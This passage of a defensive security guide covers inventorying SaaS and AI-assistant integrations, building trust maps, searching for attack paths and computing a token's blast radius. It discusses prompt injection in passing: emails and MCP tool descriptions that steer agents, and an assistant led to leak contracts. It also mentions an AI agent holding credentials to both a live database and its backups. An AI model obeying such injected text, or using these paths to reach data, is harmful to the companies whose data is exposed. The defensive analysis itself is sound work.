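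Since September 2025, Salesforce has blocked most users from connected apps that an administrator has not installed. But Salesforce's *Get ready for changes to connected app usage restrictions* (2025) says that people who had already authorised an app could generally keep using it, so the oldest connections, which nobody may remember approving, can remain in use. The inventory should also name the people with either of two permissions that bypass the restriction, "Approve Uninstalled Connected Apps" and "Use Any API Client".

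### What GitHub's owners can and cannot see

On GitHub, visibility depends on the type of credential. This table draws on the reference list that GitHub publishes for audits and security incidents.

| Credential | Lifetime | What an organisation's owner can list |
|---|---|---|
| Personal access token, older "classic" type | Long-lived | Nothing directly; with enforced single sign-on, the tokens authorised for the organisation |
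| Personal access token, fine-grained type | Up to a year, or no expiry | Each token |
| OAuth app token | Long-lived | Not individual sign-on authorisations |
| GitHub App installation token | One hour | The installed app, its permissions and its repositories |
| User's SSH key, for command-line access | Long-lived | With enforced single sign-on, the keys authorised for the organisation |
| Deploy key, for one repository | Long-lived | Each key, repository by repository, with administrator rights there |

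When a company uses single sign-on, employees reach its GitHub organisation through the company's own login service and must authorise their classic tokens and SSH keys for that organisation. GitHub's *Credential Authorizations API* (2019) introduced a way for Enterprise Cloud customers to export these authorisations with their dates. Companies without single sign-on have no equivalent list and must ask each developer. They can also prohibit classic tokens and require approval for fine-grained ones, as GitHub's *Managing programmatic access to your organization* describes, so that their list of fine-grained tokens is complete from then on.

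If the personal access token behind the breach was fine-grained, Klue's owners could have found it in a list. They could not have done so if it was a classic token and the company did not enforce single sign-on.

### Integration accounts, static keys, connectors and MCP servers

Some integration accounts are missing from lists of user consent because no user consented to them. In Google Workspace, a super administrator can use domain-wide delegation to let a service account read employees' data without each employee's consent. Google's *Control API access with domain-wide delegation* lists migration tools and in-house automation as typical uses. Migration tools deserve a close look because their access may outlast the migration. In Salesforce, a reviewer can sort the token export by user to find accounts that do not belong to a person.

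Static keys take longer to list because copies can be anywhere. The reviewer can start with the pages where the issuing platforms list them, then check the company's password and secret stores, its build system settings, and the environment variables of its hosted applications. The inventory should identify each key by its name or last few characters and never contain the key itself.

AI assistants have their own settings pages. In ChatGPT, administrators can review plugins and the apps inside them. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes installing a plugin and allowing access to its apps as separate controls. A list of installed plugins therefore doesn't show which apps the assistant can reach. On the ChatGPT Business plan, apps are enabled by default, so a company may have many available even if nobody there has opened the page. On Claude's Team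 and Enterprise plans, an owner has to enable connectors before members can use them, according to Anthropic.

The reviewer needs both these settings, which show the connectors employees may use, and the platform exports, which show the accounts they have linked. An administrator can also authorise a connector once for everyone through the company's login service, and Anthropic says employees then receive access automatically when they first log in. The entry for such a connector should name the groups that receive it.

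An MCP server that calls another platform needs two entries, one for the credential the agent presents to the server and one for the credential the server presents to the platform. Servers on employees' computers are easy to miss. They are listed in the configuration file of the program that starts them, so the reviewer has to ask developers for these files or search company laptops for them. The files often contain a static key as well.

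### A completed entry

This invented entry describes the manufacturer's AI assistant and its access to mail. The last column helps anyone who later has to judge how reliable the inventory is.

| Field | Entry | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | AI assistant to Google mail, with the application's client ID | Google's list of accessed apps |
| Owner | Head of sales; deputy: sales operations manager | Agreed with both |
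| Purpose | Summarise price enquiries and send replies | Head of sales |
| Scope | Read all mail; send mail | Google's list of accessed apps |
| Form of access | Permission from each of 14 users | Per-employee export |
| Where the token is stored | A token vault that another company runs for the vendor | Vendor's written answer, 9 November 2026 |
| Last use | 2 December 2026 | Google's log |
| Expiry | No fixed date; ends after six months without use, or when the user changes their password | Google's rules for mail |
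| Who can revoke it | Each user; Workspace administrators | Tested on one account |

The owner should be someone who can say whether the company still needs the connection, which is rarely someone in the IT department. The storage field, which no platform export contains, is the hardest to fill. An intruder in the token vault could use the tokens stored there, so this field supplies many of the links in a trust map. If the reviewer cannot find something out, they should enter "unknown" and the date of the last attempt, because a blank could also mean that nobody looked.

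### What the exports miss

Employees connect tools on platforms their company does not administer, or without using a platform's consent screen. The Hacker News reports, for example, that Meta's Muse agent has a Mac app that can read files, notes, calendars and email on a laptop with the user's permission. No Google or Microsoft export would show that access, or the access an assistant on a personal account gets when an employee pastes in company files.

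For company accounts, Google's administrator console lists the applications that users have authorised, and Microsoft's has a tab for user consent. Neither console covers consent on other companies' platforms. Push Security's *Malicious OAuth integrations* is right about this gap, but its claim that the consoles are "structurally blind" to permissions that users grant themselves is wrong for company accounts. Push Security sells a browser tool to find these permissions.

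The exports also show which vendor holds a token but, as in the Drift case, not where the vendor stores it or which of the vendor's suppliers could access it. They omit keys that someone has pasted into a support ticket or document.

Dormant credentials often appear in the exports but look the same as active ones, because neither Google's list of applications nor Microsoft's grant record gives a date of last use. In Google editions that log API calls, a reviewer can mark an application as dormant if it made no calls in the past six months, which is as far back as the log goes.

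GitHub revokes personal access tokens and deletes SSH keys that have gone unused for a year, but its reference list includes no such rule for deploy keys. If the GitHub token used in the Klue breach was the credential from the abandoned 2022 pilot, something had probably kept using it, because GitHub would otherwise have revoked it by 2026.

### Ways to fill the gaps

The costs in this table are rough judgements, since prices vary by contract.

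| Method | What it finds | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent logs | Recent grants on platforms the company administers, including those by users | Grants older than the log; static keys; other platforms | Low, because the platform already keeps the log |
| API logs | Applications and accounts in use, including unlisted ones | Dormant credentials; platforms without such logs | Medium: a higher licence tier, storage and analysis |
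| Browser records | New consents on many platforms, including those the company does not administer | Earlier grants; browsers without the tool; keys and integration accounts | Medium to high: licences, installation and a privacy review |
| Network records | Connections from company devices to AI services | Calls from a vendor's servers to a platform, which never cross the company's network | Medium, or low if the company already keeps them |
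| Secret scanning | Keys in tickets, documents and code | Passwords with no recognisable pattern; text the scanner cannot open | Low for software; staff time to check the results |
| Asking vendors | Where tokens are stored and which suppliers can reach them | Whatever the vendor does not know or will not disclose | Staff time, and weeks of waiting |

Consent logs should come first because they cost almost nothing. Scanning support tickets should come second, given the Drift theft. Few companies have time to chase every vendor for answers, so questions should go first to vendors with access to mail, customer records or code. A browser tool makes most sense for a company whose employees use many platforms that the company does not administer. A company that keeps nearly everything in Google and Salesforce can learn most of what it needs from those platforms' own records.

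Network records may not show integrations. When a vendor's server reads a mailbox at Google, the data passes between two outside companies, so the customer's firewall doesn't record it.

### How many integrations companies have

Reliable figures on how many AI integrations organisations have are scarce. Push Security publishes an average per organisation, but not how many organisations it counted or how it chose them. If they are its own customers, they may have bought its product because they already had a problem. The average could describe firms of 50 people or 50,000, so a particular company can't use it to estimate how many integrations it will find.

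Published counts can also differ because surveys measure different things. If 400 employees each link one assistant to three platforms, a survey could report one application, three integrations or 1,200 grants. Counts also depend on whether they include the platform's own applications. Salesforce's usage page lists its own apps alongside all others, according to *Manage Current OAuth Connected App Sessions*. To see whether its number is growing, a company should pick one definition and repeat the same export every quarter.

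### A test for completeness

A reviewer can test the inventory by taking a random sample of API calls from the logs and tracing each one to an entry. Someone who did not compile the inventory should draw the sample. Google's *OAuth Token Audit Activity Events* lists the log fields that make this possible, including the application's client ID and the API it used. The tester looks up the client ID in the inventory, then checks that the entry covers the user in the log record and that its scopes permit this kind of call. The tester then asks the entry's owner which task made the call. A trace fails if there is no entry, if the entry doesn't fit the call, or if the owner has left the company or can't explain the call.

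If the tester draws 300 calls at random and traces every one to an entry in the inventory, the tester can be 95% confident that the inventory accounts for at least about 99% of calls in the log. (If 1% of calls were untraceable, the chance of drawing none of them would be 0.99^300, or about 5%.) If six calls can't be traced, the tester should add the missing entries and find out why each was missing, because a forgotten export or an unlisted type of key has probably hidden others.

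A random sample of calls mostly tests the busiest integrations. If a forgotten application made 20 of a million calls, a sample of 300 has only a 0.6% chance of including one of them. The tester should also extract every distinct client ID from the log and compare the whole set with the inventory. A script can do this in minutes, and it finds every application in the log, however few calls the application made.

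The test depends on what each platform logs. Some Google editions log grants but not API calls, so a tester there can check only whether recent grants appear in the inventory. Microsoft says its sign-in log records the application ID, user and network address of each sign-in, and a tester can check these against the inventory too. Salesforce's use counts cannot replace a log because they come from the same export as the inventory and miss anything the export left out.

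Dormant credentials make no calls, so neither the sample nor the comparison will find them. To test whether the inventory includes them, a colleague can authorise a harmless application on a test account and leave it unused, or put a fake key in a support ticket, without telling the people who maintain the inventory. Google's list of accessed apps updates late, so the tester should wait at least two days before counting a missing entry as a failure.

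## Drawing the trust map and finding attack paths

An inventory lists connections one at a time, but an attacker may use several in a row. A reviewer can find out where such a sequence could lead by turning the inventory into a trust map, a directed graph whose nodes are accounts, tokens, services and data stores. The map has a link from u to v when control of u lets an attacker act in v.

The inventory entry for the manufacturer's AI assistant yields several links. A token vault stores the assistant's tokens, so a link runs from the vault to each of the 14 employees' mailboxes. Google Workspace administrators control the employees' accounts, so links also run from the administrators' accounts to those mailboxes. The assistant reads price enquiries from outside senders, so another link runs from those senders to the assistant.

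"Act in" can mean anything from reading one folder to changing every setting, and the level of access determines where a path can go next. Someone who can only read the customer database may find a password there but can't create a new user. Each platform therefore needs a separate node for each level of access that allows different next steps, such as "read customer records" and "administer the customer database". If the map has only one node for the database, every read-only token will appear to lead to full control of it.

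The reviewer can save work by merging nodes that lead to the same places. For example, 13 of the 14 mailboxes might share a node. If the last one belongs to the person who administers the customer database, it needs its own node, or the map will show a path to the database from all 14.

### Six kinds of link

Most links between business platforms are of one of these kinds.

| Kind of link | Draw it from u to v when | Example |
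|---|---|---|
| Stored token | u holds a credential that v accepts | A vendor's token store → an employee's mailbox |
| Secret found in data | A reader of u can find a key or password for v | Support cases → a cloud account whose key someone pasted into a case |
| Account recovery or single sign-on through a mailbox | v sends password resets to u, or accepts u's login | The sales manager's mailbox → the customer database |
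| Code that gets deployed | v runs code that someone in control of u can change | A code repository → the live service built from it |
| Text that steers an agent | v is an agent that reads text from u | A public enquiry form → the assistant that reads the enquiries |
| Administrative control | u can change v's users, settings or permissions | A Workspace administrator's account → every mailbox in the company |

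An attacker's level of access to a mailbox determines which other accounts they can reach from it. An attacker who can read mail can use a password-reset message, but needs the employee's login to enter a service through single sign-on. SANS, a security training organisation, describes attackers who link a company's accounts into a "daisy chain" that leads to a target. Such attacks are hard to detect because the steps look like normal business procedures.

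A code repository often connects to more than the service it builds. SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for GitHub in BloodHound Enterprise* (2026) describes a pattern from the security company's simulated attacks. Testers who controlled a developer's computer went on to control a repository. From there, they could use a cloud role (a set of permissions that a program can take on) and change software that the target company sent to its customers.

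Text that steers an agent can come from a connector as well as an email. Shen and colleagues point out that a model chooses MCP tools by reading free-text descriptions, which the protocol does not check. On the trust map, anyone who can edit a tool's description therefore has a link to every agent that loads it.

### Why a diagram of data flows is not enough

Control often runs in a different direction from data, so the data flow diagram that many companies already have, often for privacy compliance, is not a reliable trust map. For example, when an AI assistant reads an employee's mail, the data flows from the mailbox to the assistant's vendor, but an attacker who breaches the vendor's token store can use the stolen token to get into the mailbox.

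The diagram omits several other links. No data passes between a support case and the cloud account whose key it contains. An administrator's account may exchange no business data with the mailboxes it controls, and a password reset does not appear until someone requests one. Diagrams of business data also tend to omit the systems that build and deploy code. Only text that steers an agent usually appears with its arrow in the right direction, but it looks like any other incoming data.

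The data-flow diagram is still useful for finding copies. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* distinguishes the transfer of a right from the transfer of information, because a person can see a document's contents without permission to open it. If a nightly job copies customer records into a shared spreadsheet, anyone who can open the spreadsheet can read those records without a login to the database. The map should therefore show the spreadsheet as another way to reach "read customer records".

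### Searching forwards and backwards

Breadth-first search finds everything an attacker could reach from a given node. It adds the nodes one link away, then the nodes one link beyond those, and stops when it finds no new nodes. Some steps require two things at once (an AND condition), so in this version each link has one target and a list of sources, and the attacker must have every source to reach the target.

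```
reached = {start}
queue = [start]
while queue is not empty:
    u = remove the first node from queue
    for each link L that has u among its sources:
        if all sources of L are in reached
           and L.target is not in reached:
            add L.target to reached
            came_from[L.target] = L
            add L.target to queue
```

At the end, "reached" contains every node the attacker could get to, and "came_from" records the link that led to each one, so the reviewer can trace any result back to the start. The map represents two ways into a mailbox as two links, so alternative routes need no special treatment.

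A vendor's refresh token and client secret are a typical AND condition because they usually work only together. In the three-company example, a search from the monitoring company reaches the vendor's database, both credentials and then the manufacturer's mailbox. If the vendor moves the client secret to a store that the monitoring company can't read, the same search stops at the refresh token. Likewise, a password reset has two sources if the service also requires a second factor.

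A data leak through an agent also needs an AND condition. The map can show the leak as a node called "contracts in an outsider's hands", which is reached only if the steered assistant can both read contracts and send data out. An attacker can use any secret in the contracts only after reaching that node.

A backward search starts from something valuable, such as the company's main cloud account. It finds the links that lead there, adds all their sources, and repeats. This is quicker when a reviewer has a few critical targets and hundreds of possible entry points. The search returns every node that could contribute to an attack, including some that are useless alone because of an AND condition. A forward search from each of those nodes shows which ones are enough on their own.

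Searches from single nodes miss attacks that begin with two separate break-ins, such as one that yields the token and another that yields the client secret. Starting the search with both nodes of a pair in "reached" can find these attacks. A map with 300 nodes has 44,850 pairs, which a computer can check quickly.

The search never removes a node from "reached", so it assumes that attackers keep whatever they gain. *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool* (Sommestad and Sandström, 2015) reports that most attack-graph tools make the same assumption to keep the analysis simple. The assumption can overestimate what an attacker can reach, since a defender may revoke a token halfway through an attack.

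If no link has an AND condition, breadth-first search also finds the path with the fewest links, but an attacker would not always choose that path. In *Extending The Take-Grant Protection System*, Frank and Bishop (1996) describe software pirates who would take a longer route to avoid sending messages through an anti-piracy group's site. They assign a weight to each step and use Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the route with the lowest total weight through a graph.

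### What the 1976 undecidability result implies

For about fifty years, researchers have studied how permissions can spread. The best-known result, from *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976), is negative and may seem to rule out finding attack paths. The paper represents a system's permissions as a table, with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or other object, and rights in the cells. Commands change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys users and objects.

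They asked whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that did not have it before, and proved that no algorithm can answer this for every system. The proof builds a set of commands that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each user in the table represents one cell of the machine's tape, and the right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can predict for every Turing machine.

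A reviewer can still search a trust map. The map is a fixed, finite graph, and the search adds each node at most once, so it always finishes. The theorem applies to the harder question of whether some future series of new accounts, applications and grants could give an outsider access. Harrison and colleagues stress that even this question may still be answerable for a particular system. If a system can't create new users or objects, an algorithm can always answer it, though probably not in a practical amount of time for large tables.

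A company can more easily predict which attack paths could appear later if it restricts what can change, for instance by letting only administrators approve new applications. It can then search the map again after each approval.

Harrison and colleagues suggest removing "reliable" users before asking whether a right can leak, because an owner can always give access away and the answer would otherwise be a trivial yes. A search of the trust map from an outsider's email address should likewise not assume that an administrator will help. A separate search from the administrator's own account shows what would happen if someone stole that account.

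*The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, later addressed two errors in the 1976 paper, neither of which overturns the main theorem. One was in a proof about a restricted case in which each command makes a single change.

O'Reilly's *Foundational Results* describes a more encouraging result that Jones, Lipton and Snyder published in the same year. Their take-grant model represents permissions as a graph with four fixed rules for changing it. Under the "take" rule, if x has the right to take from y, x can acquire any right y has over z. Under the "grant" rule, x can give y a right that x has. The other two rules create nodes and remove rights. With only these four rules, an algorithm can decide, in time proportional to the size of the graph, whether a right can spread.

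The "take" rule closely matches how stored tokens work, since anyone who can read a vendor's token store can acquire the rights of every bearer token in it. Bishop explains that the model also distinguishes sharing from theft, in which no owner of a right gives it away. Trust maps deal mostly with theft.

Military and government networks had a related problem called the cascade problem. Inspectors approved each computer separately for certain kinds of data, but an attacker could still pass data improperly through a series of approved computers. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) gives an algorithm for finding these routes. A company that approves its integrations one by one has much the same problem.

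### Attack graphs, Heat-ray and BloodHound

Attack graphs apply these ideas to real networks. MulVAL (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) is an influential early tool designed to work out how software flaws and network settings combine. It takes facts about a network, such as "this server runs this program", and applies rules that each have several conditions and one conclusion. For instance, it concludes that an attacker can run code on a server if a program there has a suitable flaw and the attacker can reach that program over the network. Each rule works like a link with several sources in the pseudocode. Once it has the data, MulVAL can analyse thousands of machines in seconds.

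MulVAL also covers features that work as designed. System administrators told Ou and colleagues that a common file-sharing system had contributed to many intrusions, because an attacker who controlled one permitted machine could sometimes read every file on the server. Under a similar rule for integrations, an attacker who can read a refresh token and the client secret can read the mailbox if nobody has revoked the grant.

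Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) showed in *Heat-ray* how far such paths can reach in a real organisation. They studied attacks that begin on one computer, use the logins of people signed in there to take over other computers, and then repeat the process from those. They built a graph from eight and a half days of data from March 2007. It had 351,919 nodes (machines, accounts and security groups) and about 4.5 million links, each meaning that one node could control another.

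Dunagan and colleagues picked 1,000 machines at random from those in use. An attacker starting from any one of 981 of them could have taken over more than 1,000 others. After ten rounds of changes that Heat-ray proposed and the researchers judged practical, this was true of only 41 of 1,000 machines. The exposure came mostly from many decisions to grant access, each of which had seemed reasonable to whoever made it.

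BloodHound, released in 2016, made this kind of analysis available to ordinary security teams. It first covered Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a company's accounts and computers, and later added Entra ID.

### What current tools can map

BloodHound can now follow paths across several companies' platforms. Version 8.0 introduced OpenGraph, which extends the map to systems such as GitHub and Snowflake, according to MSSP Alert's *SpecterOps Extends BloodHound to Uncover Hidden Identity Risks Across More Systems*. In March 2026, SpecterOps, which develops BloodHound, announced official extensions for GitHub, Okta (a login service), and Jamf (which manages Apple computers).

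Kohler (2026), chief product officer at SpecterOps, describes an attack path found at a client during early testing in *BloodHound Enterprise Expands Beyond Microsoft*. Any employee with an account provisioned through Okta could take over critical GitHub repositories, and through them highly privileged roles in Amazon's cloud. Kohler notes that such a path can exist even when the Okta and GitHub administrators have each configured their own platform correctly. SpecterOps' *Attack Paths Don’t Stop at Identity Providers* (2026) attributes these paths to single sign-on and other links between platforms that companies seldom examine together.

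These extensions are most useful for administrative control, single sign-on and deployed code. They map a company's own platforms, so they can't show who has access to a vendor's token store. The reviewer has to add that information from the inventory. A company with a few dozen integrations may not need a product, because a short script can search a spreadsheet of links.

Tools for mapping AI agents are mostly research prototypes. Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025) built *ATAG* by extending MulVAL with facts about which agents receive a user's input, which tools they can use, how they pass data to one another and which outside services they contact. They also built a database of known attacks on specific models. To test ATAG, they attacked a trip planner and an automatic email responder and graphed those attacks. The tests show that ATAG can represent an attack its users already know about,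 which is easier than predicting a new one. The database also needs constant updating, because an attack that worked on one model may fail on its successor.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, contains a graph that runs from text an attacker controls, through the model's decision, to a harmful action such as changing a file. It marks the links that a filter or other check might block. A reviewer can likewise record the defence on each link, then search for attack paths with and without those defences.

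MulVAL is still in use. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) describes a system that gives MulVAL's attack graphs to an AI agent that tests networks for weaknesses. Each step in a graph comes with the fact or rule behind it. Links in a trust map should have the same kind of support, so that a colleague can check whether a surprising path is real.

### How accurate attack graphs have been

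Sommestad and Sandström ran what they believed was the first test of an attack-graph tool against real attack attempts. They set up 199 machines in eight fictitious organisations, scanned them for flaws and used the tool, MulVAL, to predict which machines attackers could take over. Two teams of security specialists then attacked the networks for two days.

The attackers took over 29% of the machines that MulVAL had marked as impossible to compromise, but less than 10% of those it had marked as possible to compromise. Sommestad and Sandström mainly blame the scanner's inaccuracy and the way MulVAL interpreted information about flaws. They see little reason to doubt the tool's logic, given correct data.

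The 29% figure is a poor guide to how often a trust map would be wrong. The test covered software flaws, which scanners often miss, whereas platforms keep fairly exact records of many permissions. The machines were also deliberately out of date, and their simulated users opened every attachment. A low success rate on "possible" machines may be partly due to the teams running out of time or having no interest in them. But an attack graph depends on accurate data, and a trust map that omits a vendor's undisclosed suppliers or a forgotten key can be just as wrong.

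There appears to be no comparable published test of BloodHound's OpenGraph extensions or of ATAG. SpecterOps' *Expand Identity Attack Path Management to Okta, Github, and Mac* advertises a 35% reduction in risk, but a customer could use the product to remove many permissions and still have attack paths that it missed. A buyer would learn more by asking how many of the reported paths were usable and how many paths human testers found that the product had missed.

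### Four ways a map goes wrong

Missing links are the most dangerous error because they make an exposed system look safe. If a vendor has not said who can read its token store, the reviewer should add a node called "unknown supplier", link it to the store, and mark the link as suspected. The reviewer can then search for attack paths twice, first using only confirmed links and then including suspected ones. If a critical target is reachable only in the second search, the reviewer should first ask the vendor about the suspected links on that path.

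A trust map can also include links that do not work in practice. A platform may accept a token only from the vendor's network addresses, or an old key may belong to a disabled account. If the map has too many such links, it wastes people's time and they may stop taking its warnings seriously. The reviewer can try a doubtful link with a test account and record the result and date. One failed attempt is weak evidence that the link is unusable, because the tester may have missed a method that an attacker would find. A link with an address restriction is better kept on the map with an AND condition, showing that the attacker needs both the token and access to the vendor's network, because the restriction no longer helps once the attacker is inside that network.

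Permissions also change while the reviewer is collecting them. Dunagan and colleagues had this problem with Heat-ray, whose data came from systems that checked administrators' privileges only periodically. If one export dates from Monday and another from Friday, the map may combine links that never existed at the same time. Such a path may still work, since an attacker could copy a password from a support case on Monday and use it on Friday. But if the company closed a cloud account on Monday, an attacker could not get into it with a password that first appeared on Friday. The reviewer should therefore record the dates on which each link is known to have existed.

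Heat-ray ignored login times, which amounted to assuming that people would keep signing in to the same machines. Dunagan and colleagues then tested the opposite assumption, that no login would recur and credentials would disappear immediately after use. In the median case, an attacker could still take over more than 700 machines within a day. A reviewer can make a similar comparison by searching for attack paths once with every link from the past month and once with only today's. Paths that appear in both searches are the most urgent. MCP connectors need frequent checks because a server can change its behaviour after a reviewer has approved it, as Shen and colleagues warn.

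Agents add another kind of uncertainty, because the same email may steer an agent one day and fail the next. The link still belongs on the map, labeled so that the reviewer can also search for paths without it. An approval prompt can be drawn as an AND condition, with the user's approval as the second source. The reviewer should usually assume that an attacker can get that approval, because many testers in Anthropic's study accepted a dangerous command.

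An agent's permissions can also depend on what it has already done. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a rule that forbids an agent from sending anything outside the company once it has read confidential material in the same session. Most permission systems can't enforce this because they check each request separately. Google's Zanzibar, for example, stores permissions as a graph and can check whether an account may open a document, but not whether opening it and then sending an email amounts to a leak. If a company enforces such a rule, the reviewer can remove the link from "read contracts" and "send mail" to "contracts in an outsider's hands". Otherwise the link should stay, even though each action is permitted separately.

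### Testing the map against a past breach

A good final test is to check that the map can reproduce a past breach. The theft through Drift suits this test because Google described much of it in detail. A former Drift customer should build the map from exports made before August 2025, if it kept any. Other companies can choose a current vendor with similar access. The search for attack paths should start from the vendor.

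The search should reach the customer records, then the support cases, and then any cloud account whose key was in one of those cases. If the map is based only on lists of connected applications, the search will stop at the customer records. The reviewer then knows the map lacks links for secrets stored in data. The reviewer should scan the cases for secrets instead of adding one link by hand to pass the test.

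The Klue and Vercel breaches can be used to test a map for other kinds of link. To show the Klue attack path, a vendor's map needs a link from its code repository to the service that handles customers' tokens. For the Vercel breach, the map needs a path from one employee's Google account to internal systems. Nobody has published how the attacker made that step, so a company can only check whether its map covers the likely routes, such as single sign-on and passwords in email.

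A map can also pass because it has too many links. If every node were linked to every other, the search would reproduce any breach, so the reviewer should check that the search does not reach anything the attackers could not. In the Drift case, that includes every mailbox that nobody had connected to Drift Email. If the search reaches those mailboxes, the reviewer has probably merged nodes that should be separate, or confused one employee's permission with an administrator's.

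Hindsight is harder to rule out, because someone who has read about a breach will tend to draw the links the attackers used. It helps if one person builds the map and another chooses the breach afterwards. The best test may be a report of a simulated attack on the company itself that the map's builder has not seen. The other person runs the search from the testers' starting point, and the two count how many of the testers' steps were already on the map.

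## Calculating the blast radius of one token

A path on the trust map shows that an attacker could get from a token to a data store, but not how much they would find there. To compare tokens, a reviewer can give each node v a value w(v), such as the number of customer records it holds. The blast radius of a token t is the sum of these values over every node that someone holding t can reach:

B(t) = Σ w(v), over all v in Reach(t)

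Reach(t) is the set of nodes that a forward search of the map finds from t, so each node counts once, even if several paths lead to it. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (Taipale and Lainio, 2026) uses the same kind of sum to work out how a company should divide its services into groups with separate credentials.

B(t) has a direct part, which the token itself opens, and a transitive part, which takes at least one further link to reach. An administrator can usually work out the direct part from the token's scopes and the account behind it. An estimate of the transitive part is only as accurate as the map of links between systems.

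### Reading and changing data

The reviewer should calculate B(t) separately for reading and for changing data, because the results can differ a lot. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched about ten million websites for credentials that developers had left in the pages, and found 119 working GitHub tokens. Together, the tokens allowed changes to 9,720 repositories but added read access to only the 4,270 private ones, because anyone could already read the 5,450 public ones.

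Individual tokens opened between zero and 3,496 repositories, so the average of about 82 is a poor estimate for any one token. Repositories also differ in value. One token gave administrative access to the code that sets up a company's entire infrastructure, and to its payment services.

If a token reaches backups, the reviewer should assess deletion separately from reading. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an incident in which an AI agent held a credential that worked for both a live database and its recovery data. Reading a second copy of the same records exposes nothing new, so the reviewer should count those records once for read access. But losing both copies is far worse than losing either one, and adding their separate values would understate the damage. The reviewer can instead add a node called "live data and backup both deleted", give it a high value, and require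 access to both copies to reach it.

### A worked example

Suppose a company uses an AI assistant from a vendor (V) that holds tokens for the company's mail (M), customer records (C) and code host (R). C holds 500,000 records. The company also has a cloud store (K) with 2,000,000 other records, and a deployment platform (D) that runs its live software. V has no token for K or D, but an attacker could reach them through the systems V can access.

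| Link | Why it exists | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| C → K | Support cases in C contain keys for K | 0.3 |
| M → D | D sends password resets to M | 0.2 |
| R → D | D runs code from R | 0.5 |
| D → K | D stores a credential for K | 0.6 |

We first assume that every link works. The customer-records token gives direct access to 500,000 records, and the keys in the support cases give access to another 2,000,000, so B is 2,500,000. If the company limits the token to sales opportunities, its holder can read 50,000 records and no support cases. This removes the link to K, so B falls to 50,000. The limit reduces the number of directly accessible records by 90% and the total by 98%.

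B is 2,000,000 for both the mail token and the code token, because each leads through D to K. A reviewer who checked only scopes would rank both as harmless, since neither opens customer records directly. The totals for the three tokens add up to 6,500,000, which is more records than the company has, because K's records are counted three times. To find out what a break-in at V could expose, the reviewer should run one search that starts with all three tokens, which gives 2,500,000.

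The figures for changing data may be quite different. If the customer-records token is read-only but a key in the support cases gives full control of K, whoever holds the token can change everything in K but nothing in C.

### When the whole vendor is compromised

Now suppose that an attacker has taken over V. V's own tokens always work, while the other links work with the probabilities in the table, independently of one another. The expected loss takes four steps:

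1. The attacker fails to reach D only if both M → D and R → D fail. The chance of this is (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4, so the attacker reaches D with probability 0.6.
2. To go on from D to K, the attacker also needs D → K. This route works with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.
3. The attacker fails to reach K only if this route and C → K both fail. The chance of this is (1 − 0.36) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.448, so the attacker reaches K with probability 0.552.
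4. The attacker always gets the 500,000 records in C. The expected loss is 500,000 + 0.552 × 2,000,000 = 1,604,000 records.

If the company narrows the customer-records token to sales opportunities, C → K disappears and only the route through D remains. The expected loss is then 50,000 + 0.36 × 2,000,000 = 770,000. If the company instead removes D → K, the attacker can reach K only through the support cases, and the expected loss is 500,000 + 0.3 × 2,000,000 = 1,100,000. If it does both, no route to K remains and the loss is 50,000.

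| Version | Worst case | Chance of reaching K | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 2,500,000 | 0.552 | 1,604,000 |
| Token narrowed | 2,050,000 | 0.36 | 770,000 |
| D → K removed | 2,500,000 | 0.3 | 1,100,000 |
| Both | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 |

Made separately, the two changes save 834,000 and 504,000 records, or 1,338,000 in total. Made together, they save 1,554,000. The extra 216,000 comes from cases in which both routes to K work (probability 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.108), because closing only one route leaves the other open. A reviewer who scores each change separately will therefore underrate a pair that closes two routes to the same place.

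### Worst case or expected loss

Removing D → K leaves the worst case unchanged, because an attacker can still get from C to K, but it cuts the expected loss by almost a third. A company that could not survive the loss of K should look at the worst case. Expected loss is more useful for choosing among many modest fixes, most of which leave some path open. The worst case is the better starting point because it doesn't require estimating probabilities.

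An expected loss can also mislead people who read it as a forecast. In the first version of the example, the expected loss is 1,604,000 records, but the company loses either 500,000 or 2,500,000.

These figures assume that someone has already broken into V. To get an expected loss per year, the reviewer would multiply them by the yearly chance of a break-in, which the reviewer can't get from published breach reports. At 2%, the first figure would be about 32,000 records a year. The same chance multiplies every row of the table, so it does not affect which version is best.

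A token's short life is little reason to lower an estimate of its blast radius. An access token usually lasts an hour, but Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that lost data in the Drift theft, found that the attackers exported its support cases in just over three minutes.

### Counting records or harm

The number of stolen records is an incomplete measure of harm, because a support case may contain a working password while a contact may contain only a name and an office telephone number. AlgeriaTech's *The Anatomy of a SaaS Supply Chain Cascade* divides the 1.5 billion records that the attackers claimed to have taken through Drift into 579 million contacts, 459 million support cases, 250 million accounts, 171 million sales opportunities and 60 million users. One person may appear as a contact, as a user and in a dozen support cases, so the total is not the number of people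 affected.

Counting customer records also gives the deployment platform, D, a value of zero, although whoever controls it can change the company's live software. Suppose managers judge an attacker's control of D to be as bad as losing 1,000,000 records. The attacker reaches D with probability 0.6 in all four versions of the example, so the expected loss rises by 600,000 in each. In the version with both changes, it is 650,000 instead of 50,000.

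These values are judgements, and people will disagree about them. The reviewer should agree them with the data owners before running the calculation, because anyone who has seen the results may be tempted to adjust the values until their preferred fix ranks first. The reviewer should also report the plain record count, which anyone can check.

### Where the probabilities come from

Research on attack graphs often takes its probabilities from CVSS, a standard system for scoring the severity of software flaws. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015), for example, uses these scores to estimate an attacker's chance of successfully exploiting each flaw. A password reset or a key in a support case has no CVSS score, so a reviewer of integrations needs other evidence to estimate those chances.

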